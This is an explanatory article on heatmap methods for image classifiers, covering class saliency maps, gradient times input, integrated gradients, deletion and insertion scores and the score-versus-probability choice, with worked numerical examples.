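# Class Saliency Maps, and Heatmap Methods That Need Extra Data or Per-Image Optimisation

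## Heatmaps for image classifiers and how they are judged

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixels and outputs a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "polar bear". A heatmap is an image-sized grid of numbers showing how much each pixel or region mattered to one of those outputs, usually viewed as a coloured overlay on the picture. Heatmaps are needed because a deep network's own arithmetic is a poor explanation of its output. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that the layers form long computations that are hard to follow, and that a single pixel means little by itself.

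The target model is the classifier whose decision we want to explain. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the class saliency map, one of the earliest heatmaps for deep networks, which is computed directly from the target model's gradient. Later methods mask parts of the image and record how the output changes, or train a second network to produce the map.

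### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. A run from image to scores is called a forward pass. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and it produced 1,000 scores per image.

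Class scores have no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose "polar bear" scores 3, "arctic fox" 1 and "snowplough" 0. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the image changes so that only the fox's score drops, from 1 to −1, the polar bear's probability rises to 0.94, although its own score is still 3. Simonyan and colleagues used scores because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. Many other methods use the probability, so two heatmaps of the same picture may describe different quantities.

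### Gradients and the backward pass

The gradient of a class score with respect to the image is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

A backward pass finds the slopes by starting from the score and working back through the layers to the pixels, multiplying and adding slopes by the chain rule. Changing the inputs one at a time and rerunning the network also gives the slopes, but it has two problems that a backward pass avoids. With $n$ inputs it takes $n+1$ forward passes, or 150,529 for the image above. The result is also inexact because, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains, small changes increase the rounding error and large ones increase the approximation error.

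A network small enough to do by hand has two pixels, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and two intermediate units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad S = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

The forward pass gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 0.5$ and $S = 5$. In the backward pass, the score has slope 3 with respect to $h_1$ and −2 with respect to $h_2$. Pixel $x_1$ feeds both units with weight 1, so its slope is $3 \times 1 + (-2) \times 1 = 1$. Pixel $x_2$ feeds them with weights 2 and −1, so its slope is $3 \times 2 + (-2) \times (-1) = 8$. A small change to $x_2$ therefore moves the score eight times as far as the same change to $x_1$.

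*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) says that computing the whole gradient typically takes two to three times as many operations as the original function, and always less than six times as many. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a multiple of about four to five. In either case, the multiple does not grow with the number of pixels. The procedure does need extra memory, because the backward pass reuses intermediate values from the forward pass. Training a network uses the same procedure to compute slopes with respect to the weights, whereas a heatmap keeps the weights fixed and uses slopes with respect to the pixels.

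### Two readings of one question

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of an image drove a particular score. The gradient covers only the effect of tiny changes to pixel values. Most other methods count a part as having driven the score if the output would differ were that part missing. Using these methods requires choosing what to put in place of the missing part, because the network needs a value at every pixel.

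The usual device is a mask $M$, a grid of values from 0 to 1 saying how much of each pixel to keep, together with a reference image $R$ that fills the gaps:

$$X' = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot R$$

$X$ is the original image, $X'$ is the edited one, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) considered an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy as replacements. None of them is neutral. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of painting a region green, which may count as evidence of grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". A picture with painted-out patches is also off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the target model was trained on.

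Even with the reference image settled, the question can be read in two ways. Fong and Vedaldi framed them as a preservation game, which keeps as little of the image as possible while maintaining a high score, and a deletion game, which removes as little as possible while making the score drop sharply. Dabkowski and Gal call the results the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region, and illustrate them with a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region shows only parts of one seal's face, including whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier is still over 90% confident of "seal". The smallest destroying region is much larger, since it has to remove the evidence for seals across the whole picture. When an image contains several copies of the evidence, any one left in place is enough to keep the class.

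*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) precisely defines sufficient and necessary sets of features. Here $f(x)$ is the model's output on the full input, $f_S(x)$ is its average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and random draws from a reference distribution replace the rest, and $f_\emptyset$ is its average output when all features are replaced. A set $S$ is sufficient, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if $f_S(x)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. It is necessary if the average output when only the features in $S$ are replaced is within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset$. A sufficient set can fail to be necessary because important features remain outside it.

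The sufficient set and the necessary set must overlap if the sufficient set stays sufficient whatever else is added to it and $\epsilon$ is less than half the gap between $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$. If the sets shared nothing, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient one intact, and the output would have to be within $\epsilon$ of both $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$, which is impossible.

Real classifiers do not reliably meet that condition. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that ResNet-50 classed as "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the class to "adolescent newt", yet the network classed the whole photograph as "ladybug". Across three classifiers, the sets they found sufficient to keep the top class averaged about 4% of the image, compared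 with about 53% for sets that were also necessary and reproduced the original confidence.

Part of that gap arises because "keeping the class" may require very little confidence. In one of their examples, a washbasin, the sufficient pixels kept the label with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole picture. Dabkowski and Gal use a stricter test that requires a confident classification. Under either test, finding the best small set is NP-hard for general models, so practical methods only approximate it.

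### Where the methods do their work

Surveys sort heatmap methods in different ways. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, distinguish methods that propagate signals through the target model, methods that perturb its input, and learned explainers. When comparing how much computation methods need, it helps to ask where the computation happens and to separate methods that use images other than the one being explained.

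The methods that need the least computation take one or a few passes through the target model. The class saliency map takes a single backward pass. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes two well-known related methods that take more. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Methods that run a new search or a long series of queries for each image need much more computation. Fong and Vedaldi use per-image optimisation, adjusting a mask over 300 steps of gradient descent. According to Bau, sliding a grey square across the picture and recording the score at each position takes hundreds of forward passes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran the target model on 4,000 or 8,000 randomly masked copies of the image, depending on the network. These methods need no images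 other than the one being studied.

Other methods need extra data. The sufficiency test above, for instance, fills in missing features with draws from a reference distribution, which can come from a collection of other images. Part of the difficulty with such methods is getting suitable data.

The last option is to train an explainer network in advance. This second network learns from many images to output heatmaps for the target model. Dabkowski and Gal trained theirs on 250,000 images, after which it processed more than a hundred images a second without further access to the target model. Schinagl and colleagues combine training with per-image optimisation: they train an explainer, then optionally refine its output with a few backward passes on the image being explained.

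### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well a heatmap matches what the target model actually uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They write about language models, but the same distinction applies to images.

In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, "polar bear" is the only class in the dataset whose pictures contain snow, so a classifier can identify every polar bear by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. A heatmap that traced the bear would then look right but misrepresent what the classifier uses, while an accurate heatmap would highlight the snow and look like a failure of the method.

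Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a classifier to rely on the background. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. After the students saw the explanations, the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The sample is small, but the explanations were useful in this case because they differed from what a person would have marked.

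Human judgement is therefore the wrong way to measure fidelity. A common test compares the heatmap with a box a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, this test penalises a heatmap for correctly marking the road. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also want fidelity treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

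A heatmap assigns one number to each pixel, which fits best when the parts of an image contribute independently. In the seal photograph, how much one seal matters depends on whether the others are still visible, and a heatmap loses this information.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Nobody can directly observe what a network uses and check a heatmap against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. For heatmaps, the most familiar proxies are the deletion and insertion scores proposed by Petsiuk and colleagues. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report that researchers still often use these scores and that it remains an open question how to verify a heatmap.

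Both scores start by ranking the $N$ pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap. Let $M_k$ be the mask that equals 1 on the top $k$ pixels and 0 elsewhere. In the form that Schinagl and colleagues give, the edited images after $k$ steps are

$$X_{\text{del}}^{(k)} = (1 - M_k) \odot X + M_k \odot R, \qquad X_{\text{ins}}^{(k)} = M_k \odot X + (1 - M_k) \odot R$$

and the scores are the average probabilities of the class over all steps:

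$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(X_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(X_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

A good heatmap has a low deletion score, which means that the class probability drops sharply soon after the top-ranked pixels are removed. It also has a high insertion score, which means that a few top-ranked pixels are enough to restore the class probability.

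Take a polar-bear picture of four pixels, in which pixels 1 and 2 show snow and pixels 3 and 4 show the bear. The target model uses only snow. It gives "polar bear" a probability of 0.9 with both snow pixels present, 0.8 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. Three heatmaps rank the pixels differently:

| Ranking, most important first | Probability as pixels are deleted | Deletion score | Probability as pixels are inserted | Insertion score |
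|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (snow, then bear) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 (bear, then snow) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.475 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 (one snow pixel, bear, other snow pixel) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.825 |

The heatmap that ranks the bear first, which most people would prefer, has the worst insertion and deletion scores. The ranking 1, 3, 4, 2 starts with a single snow pixel, which is a smallest sufficient region, so its insertion score is nearly the best in the table. But the smallest destroying region is both snow pixels, and this ranking puts the second one last, so its deletion score is almost as bad as that of the bear-first heatmap. Insertion is closer to the sufficiency reading and deletion to the destruction reading, which is a good reason to report both.

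Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a heatmap ranks the pixels, so two heatmaps with very different values but the same ranking get identical scores. The choice of reference image also strongly affects the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they start with a blurred copy, because a classifier might mistake an oval patch uncovered on a blank canvas for a balloon. Schinagl and colleagues instead average over black, grey and blurred references. Møller and colleagues define the deletion curve differently, removing the least important pixels first and measuring the change in output. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore comparable only when the definitions match.

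## How a class saliency map is computed

Researchers used gradients to explain classifiers before deep networks dominated image recognition. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at the input. With two classes, a small increase in a feature makes the class more probable if the gradient for that feature is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

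In their largest test, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations. They described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, then computed the gradient for 4,512 other compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations, and nine of those came near the top when all 142 were ranked by average slope. The slopes also varied sensibly between compounds. A group called an epoxide had a positive slope in almost every compound that contained it, except in steroids, where the slope was almost always just below zero. Chemists had found decades earlier that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on both the classifier and the gradient. If the classifier had learned bad chemistry, an accurate explanation of its predictions would not have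 matched what chemists knew.

The same paper includes a small experiment on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten twos and eights. The classifier output only labels, which have no useful gradient, so Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth approximation that disagreed with it on 2% of the test digits. For some of the twos, the approximation's gradient marked the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an eight. A gradient can be large at a blank pixel because it measures how changing that pixel would affect the output.

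Simonyan and colleagues cite this work as a similar technique. They applied the idea to a deep network trained on photographs. Unlike that work, they took the gradient of the class score instead of the probability, and they discarded the signs.

### From a linear score to a map

Their derivation starts with a classifier simple enough to need no explanation method. Write the image as one long list of numbers $I$, and suppose that the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

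$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

In a linear model, raising one pixel value by one unit changes the class score by exactly that value's weight, whatever the rest of the image looks like. The size of the weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance to the class, and it is the same for every image.

A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of pixels, and the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. Close to a particular photograph $I_0$, however, a weighted sum can approximate the score. The first-order Taylor expansion gives the approximation:

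$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient of the class score at $I_0$, so one backward pass computes all of them. A different photograph of the same class has different weights.

A colour image has three slopes at each position, and a heatmap needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. If $w_{ijk}$ is the slope for colour channel $k$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the class saliency map is

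$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

If a pixel has slopes of 0.2 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.5 for blue, its value in the map is 0.9, the largest absolute slope. Adding the slopes would give −0.2, the effect of brightening all three channels equally, and would hide how strongly the score responds to green alone. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) treat how the channels are combined as a separate choice from the gradient. In their scheme, multiplying each slope by its channel's value and then summing over channels gives a different method, the linear approximation.

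Taking absolute values removes the distinction between pixels that support the class and pixels that count against it. Some evidence suggests that this loss is worth accepting. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared ways of post-processing heatmaps and found that gradient methods consistently depended on absolute values. However, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) defines its "vanilla gradient" as the signed slopes.

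Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the pixels with the largest slopes as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and wrote that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. The derivation does not guarantee this, because the Taylor expansion concerns small changes to pixel values, not the location of the object. Experiments are needed to test whether the most sensitive pixels coincide with it.

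The person making the map also has to choose the class. Simonyan and colleagues displayed maps for the highest-scoring class, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method that way. If the label is known, the true class is another option. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses true-class maps to compare the average slope on the object with the average slope off it, across 1,000 test images per network.

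### Backward through the layers

Simonyan and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The backward pass starts at the class scores, with a slope of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class. Each layer then has its own rule for turning slopes at its output into slopes at its input. In a fully connected layer, the slope at each input is the sum of the slopes at all the outputs it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight.

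A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. With $X_n$ as the layer's input, $K_n$ as its kernel and $\star$ for the sliding operation, the forward and backward rules are

$$X_{n+1} = X_n \star K_n, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \widehat{K}_n$$

where $\widehat{K}_n$ is the same kernel flipped. A one-dimensional case shows where the flip comes from. Slide the kernel (2, −1) over three values to get $y_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $y_2 = 2x_2 - x_3$, and suppose that the score has slope 3 with respect to $y_1$ and 5 with respect to $y_2$. The middle value $x_2$ feeds $y_1$ with weight −1 and $y_2$ with weight 2, so its slope is $-1 \times 3 + 2 \times 5 = 7$. The kernel's weights have met the two outputs in reverse order. The end values feed one output each,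 and their slopes are 6 and −5.

The function that replaces negative values with zero is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its backward rule is a switch:

$$X_{n+1} = \max(X_n, 0), \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial X_{n+1}} \, \mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)$$

The last factor equals 1 where the input was positive during the forward pass and 0 elsewhere, so the gradient passes through active units unchanged and becomes 0 at inactive ones. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, two related methods, change this rule and so do not compute the true gradient.

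A max-pooling layer shrinks its input by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, the whole slope goes to the position that held the largest value, and the other positions get nothing from that window. If a window holds 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and the slope at its output is 5, the slopes inside the window are 0, 5, 0 and 0. Where windows overlap, a position that held the largest value in several of them gets the sum of their slopes.

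To apply these rules, the backward pass needs values from the forward pass that show which ReLUs were active and which position held the maximum in each window. In a network built only from these layers, the score is exactly linear in the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off and the maximum in each window stays in the same position. The Taylor expansion is therefore exact under those conditions, and it starts to fail when a change to the image breaks one of them.

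### A three-pixel network by hand

A network with three pixels and two hidden units is enough to show both the calculation and a flipped switch:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 3), \qquad S = 3h_1 + 4h_2$$

Let all three pixels equal 1. In the forward pass, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, so the score is 3.

The backward pass starts with slopes of 3 at $h_1$ and 4 at $h_2$. Unit $h_1$ is active and keeps its slope, but $h_2$ is inactive, so its slope becomes 0. Pixel 1 feeds $h_1$ with weight 2, so its slope is $2 \times 3 = 6$. Pixel 2 feeds $h_1$ with weight −1 and $h_2$ with weight 1, so its slope is $-1 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 = -3$. Pixel 3 feeds only $h_2$, so its slope is 0. The gradient is therefore (6, −3, 0), and its absolute values give the map (6, 3, 0).

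Setting each pixel to zero in turn and rerunning the network gives a different picture:

| Pixel | Slope | Value in the map | Score with the pixel set to zero | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The map ranks pixel 1 as twice as important as pixel 2, yet setting either one to zero changes the score by the same amount. Near the original image the score equals $6x_1 - 3x_2$, which predicts a score of −3 when pixel 1 is zero. But the true score stops changing once pixel 1 drops to 0.5, because $h_1$ has reached zero. No hidden unit switches on or off as pixel 2 drops to zero, so the predicted score of 6 is exact.

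Because the map discards signs, pixel 2 looks like a weaker version of pixel 1, even though it counts against the class and removing it doubles the score. Pixel 3 has no effect under either measure at this image, although raising it from 1 to 3 would activate $h_2$ and bring the score to 7.

The values in the map are not shares of the score either. They add up to 9, while the score is 3 and an all-zero image scores 0. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "completeness" to mean that a heatmap's values sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. The class saliency map lacks this property, so it is safer to compare pixels within a map than to read a value as the amount a pixel contributed.

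### Why the score and not the probability

Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities, since a probability can rise merely because other scores fall. They gave this reason when describing a different technique, the class model images discussed below, for which they also tried optimising the probability and found the resulting pictures less striking. They used the score for saliency maps too, without a separate argument.

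The two choices give different maps because the probability depends on every score. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the relation. For any input number $x$,

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i P_i \frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum is the average slope over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A pixel that raises every score equally has no effect on the probability.

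If the three-pixel network has a second class with score $T = 3h_1$, both classes score 3 at the original image, and both have probability 0.5 and gradient (6, −3, 0). The gradient of the first class's probability is then zero at every pixel. For example, a slight brightening of pixel 1 raises both scores equally, so it favours neither class. The class saliency map is still (6, 3, 0), which correctly shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel but not how the pixels affect the choice between the two classes.

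Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same property of softmax, that an individual score is meaningless on its own. Adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the score gradients arbitrarily. In the example, adding $10x_3$ to both scores turns the first class's map from (6, 3, 0) into (6, 3, 10). Pixel 3 now looks the most important, although the network makes the same predictions on every image. Srinivas and Fleuret's conclusion seems right if the aim is to explain predictions, though someone studying the network's internal arithmetic may still want to know what affects a score.

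The usual argument for scores is that probability gradients shrink when the network is confident. Separating class $c$ from the others in the formula above gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c(1 - P_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{i \neq c} \alpha_i \frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{P_i}{1 - P_c}$$

The factor $P_c(1 - P_c)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999. It is the same for every pixel, so in exact arithmetic it does not change how pixels rank within one image. It matters when comparing the strength of maps across images, or when the gradients become too small for the computer to represent well. In an extreme case described by Baehrens and colleagues, the probability is at its peak, so its gradient is zero even for a feature that decides the class. They suggested using second derivatives there, which can identify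 the relevant direction unless the probability is completely flat.

The expression in the large brackets compares the chosen class with the other classes, giving the most weight to the most probable ones. Wang and Wang proposed it in 2022 to explain why a network chose one class over others. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's main experiment on nine networks. They changed each image's pixels in the direction given by a gradient, by at most 0.003 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the score gradient raised the score, while following the weighted comparison raised the probability and the accuracy. A map of the score gradient can therefore mislead a reader who is interested in the probability, and a map of the weighted comparison can mislead one who is interested in the score.

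*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as debated but reports that most methods still use scores. In the backdoor benchmark, explaining scores helped gradient methods locate the relevant region. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish at high confidence. The probability gradient is better suited to a question such as "why husky and not wolf?" because it removes the evidence that the two classes share.

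### Ten crops and the localisation test

Computing a single map takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues used ten of each for every map they published. Their classifier made its predictions from ten cropped and reflected versions of each photograph, and they likewise computed a map for each version and averaged the ten. This still takes little computation, but a map from a single pass may not look like the published examples.

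They tested the maps by using them to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly image recognition competition. Entrants in the localisation task had to give five class labels for each photograph, with a box for each label (ImageNet, 2013). An answer counted as correct if at least one of the five labels was right and its box overlapped the true box by more than 50%.

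A saliency map alone makes a poor box, because it may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's face. Simonyan and colleagues used colour to extend it:

1. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of the map, meaning the top 5%, as samples of the object. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 2,500 pixels.
2. They took the pixels below the 30% quantile as samples of the background, and left the pixels in between out of both samples.
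3. They fitted a statistical model of colour to each sample.
4. They ran GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm that assigns every pixel to object or background according to how well its colour fits each model, while discouraging boundaries between similar neighbours.
5. They kept the largest connected piece of the object region and drew a box around it.

They repeated this for each of the five most probable classes. If they averaged ten crops every time, each photograph needed 50 backward passes but only ten forward passes, because the classes can share the forward passes.

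The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, New York University's OverFeat network. OverFeat had learned from boxes that people had drawn on the training images, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had used only class labels. Their method finished second, but ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists only these two teams in the task.

Not all of the 46.4% error is due to the heatmaps, because a wrong label counts as an error however good the box is. The same network had a top-5 error of 17.7% on the classification task. If its labels were equally good in the localisation task, roughly 29% of the photographs had a correct label but no adequate box. OverFeat's best single network had a classification error of 15.7%, so by the same reasoning its figure was about 14%, and most of the gap between the teams came from the boxes.

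Simonyan and colleagues also compared the result with their entry from the previous year, which had a 50.0% error on the same data even though it was trained on bounding boxes. That entry used older techniques rather than a deep network, so the improvement may come as much from better class predictions as from the saliency maps.

The experiment shows that the gradient of a classifier trained without any boxes contains usable information about where objects are. It is weaker evidence of fidelity, because the colour segmentation can turn a patchy map into a good box and because the test, like other localisation tests, penalises heatmaps that correctly mark the background. Later comparisons of many heatmap methods on localisation have the same limitation.

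### Class model images

The 2013 paper also introduced a second kind of picture for classifiers trained on photographs, which is easy to confuse with a saliency map. A class model image is an artificial picture that shows what raises a class's score in general. It is the solution, or at least a local solution, of

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term penalises large pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, the search could keep raising the score by making the pixel values more extreme.

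The search starts from an image of zeros. Because Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted the average training image from their data, zero here means the average image and not black. Each step runs the network forward and backward and then moves the image a short way uphill:

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the network's weights never change. At the end, Simonyan and colleagues added the average image back so the result could be viewed as a picture. The method came from Erhan and colleagues, who used it in 2009 on units inside networks trained without labels.

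Saliency maps and class model images are easy to confuse because both are computed from $\partial S_c / \partial I$. A saliency map shows the magnitude of this gradient, evaluated once at a real photograph, while a class model image is the result of a search that evaluates the gradient at a series of artificial images. With a linear score the two nearly coincide, because the best image is $w_c / 2\lambda$, a scaled copy of the weights, and the saliency map of every photograph is the absolute value of those weights. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so the two no longer match. The class model images in the paper combine several aspects of a class's appearance in one picture, which no single photograph of the class would do.

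A class model image for "polar bear" might contain snow, which would suggest that the network associates snow with the class. It could not show whether snow mattered in a particular photograph, where the bear's face might have been enough. Srinivas and Fleuret doubt that such images reveal much about classification. They point out that one can read a class score as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images, so raising the score means searching for the most typical image under that density. Adding the same function to every class score would change the density, and therefore the class model image, but not the predictions.

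## What the gradient misses, and repairs that need no new data

The class saliency map has several known faults, and researchers have proposed repairs that use only the target model and the image. Some repairs need only the usual backward pass, while others take hundreds of passes. Each replaces the gradient with a different quantity that has its own faults.

### Gradient times input

Simonyan and colleagues motivated their map with a linear score, where a pixel's weight measures its importance. Fong and Vedaldi object that the gradient of $w^\top x + b$ is $w$ for every image $x$. Photographs of a polar bear and an empty street therefore get the same "polar bear" map. In a deep network the gradient does change from image to image, but they argue that this only reduces the problem. They think the problem can explain why saliency maps are diffuse and respond strongly where the image holds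 no obvious information.

They trace the fault to the kind of change that a gradient describes, which is any small change to a pixel and not deletion. If deletion means multiplying the image by a mask $m$, the relevant slope is the one with respect to the mask. Starting from a mask of ones, which deletes nothing, the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial S_c(x \odot m)}{\partial m}\right|_{m=1} = \nabla S_c(x) \odot x$$

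This is gradient times input. For a linear score, each pixel gets $w_i x_i$, which is exactly what it adds to the score. The method takes one extra multiplication per input number.

Every pixel in the previous section's three-pixel network equals 1, so gradient times input is the signed gradient, (6, −3, 0). These values add up to the score of 3. But the earlier table showed that setting pixel 1 to zero lowers the score by only 3, not 6. Gradient times input uses the score's rate of change at the start of a deletion, and that rate can change before the pixel reaches zero.

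Multiplying by the image also creates a blind spot. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the heatmap can never highlight the ball, because the mask fades pixels towards zero and a pixel already at zero cannot fade. If the mask fades pixels towards another reference image $R$, the derivative becomes $\nabla S_c(x) \odot (x - R)$, and the heatmap instead misses pixels that match $R$. In a network that subtracts the average training image from its inputs, zero stands for that average, so pixels close to the average disappear from the map.

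Changing the reference can reverse the sign of a pixel's contribution. Suppose a pixel on a dark ball has the value 0.1 and a slope of −5, so darkening it would raise the class score. Multiplying the value by the slope gives −0.5, weak evidence against the class. Against a white reference with value 1, the result is $-5 \times (0.1 - 1) = 4.5$, strong evidence for the class. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this dependence on context is why absolute gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet photographs, whereas signs are useful for handwritten digits that are always white.

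The products look sharper than raw gradients, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the heatmap even where the gradient has none.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A pixel can cause a high score and still have a slope of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

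$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same thing can happen in a photograph when the evidence for a class is so strong that slightly more or less of it does not change the output.

Their repair, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. A baseline is another name for a reference image. For input number $i$ of a network with output $F$,

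$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope along a straight line between the two images, and the factor in front is how much the input number changes along that line. For the network above with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole output.

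The result changes with the baseline. From a baseline of 0.5, the slope is 1 along a third of the line and the distance is 1.5, so the result is 0.5. From 1, the result is 0. All three results are correct, because integrated gradients always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, and the outputs at the three baselines are 0, 0.5 and 1. The heatmap therefore explains the difference in output between the image and the baseline, so its meaning depends on the baseline chosen.

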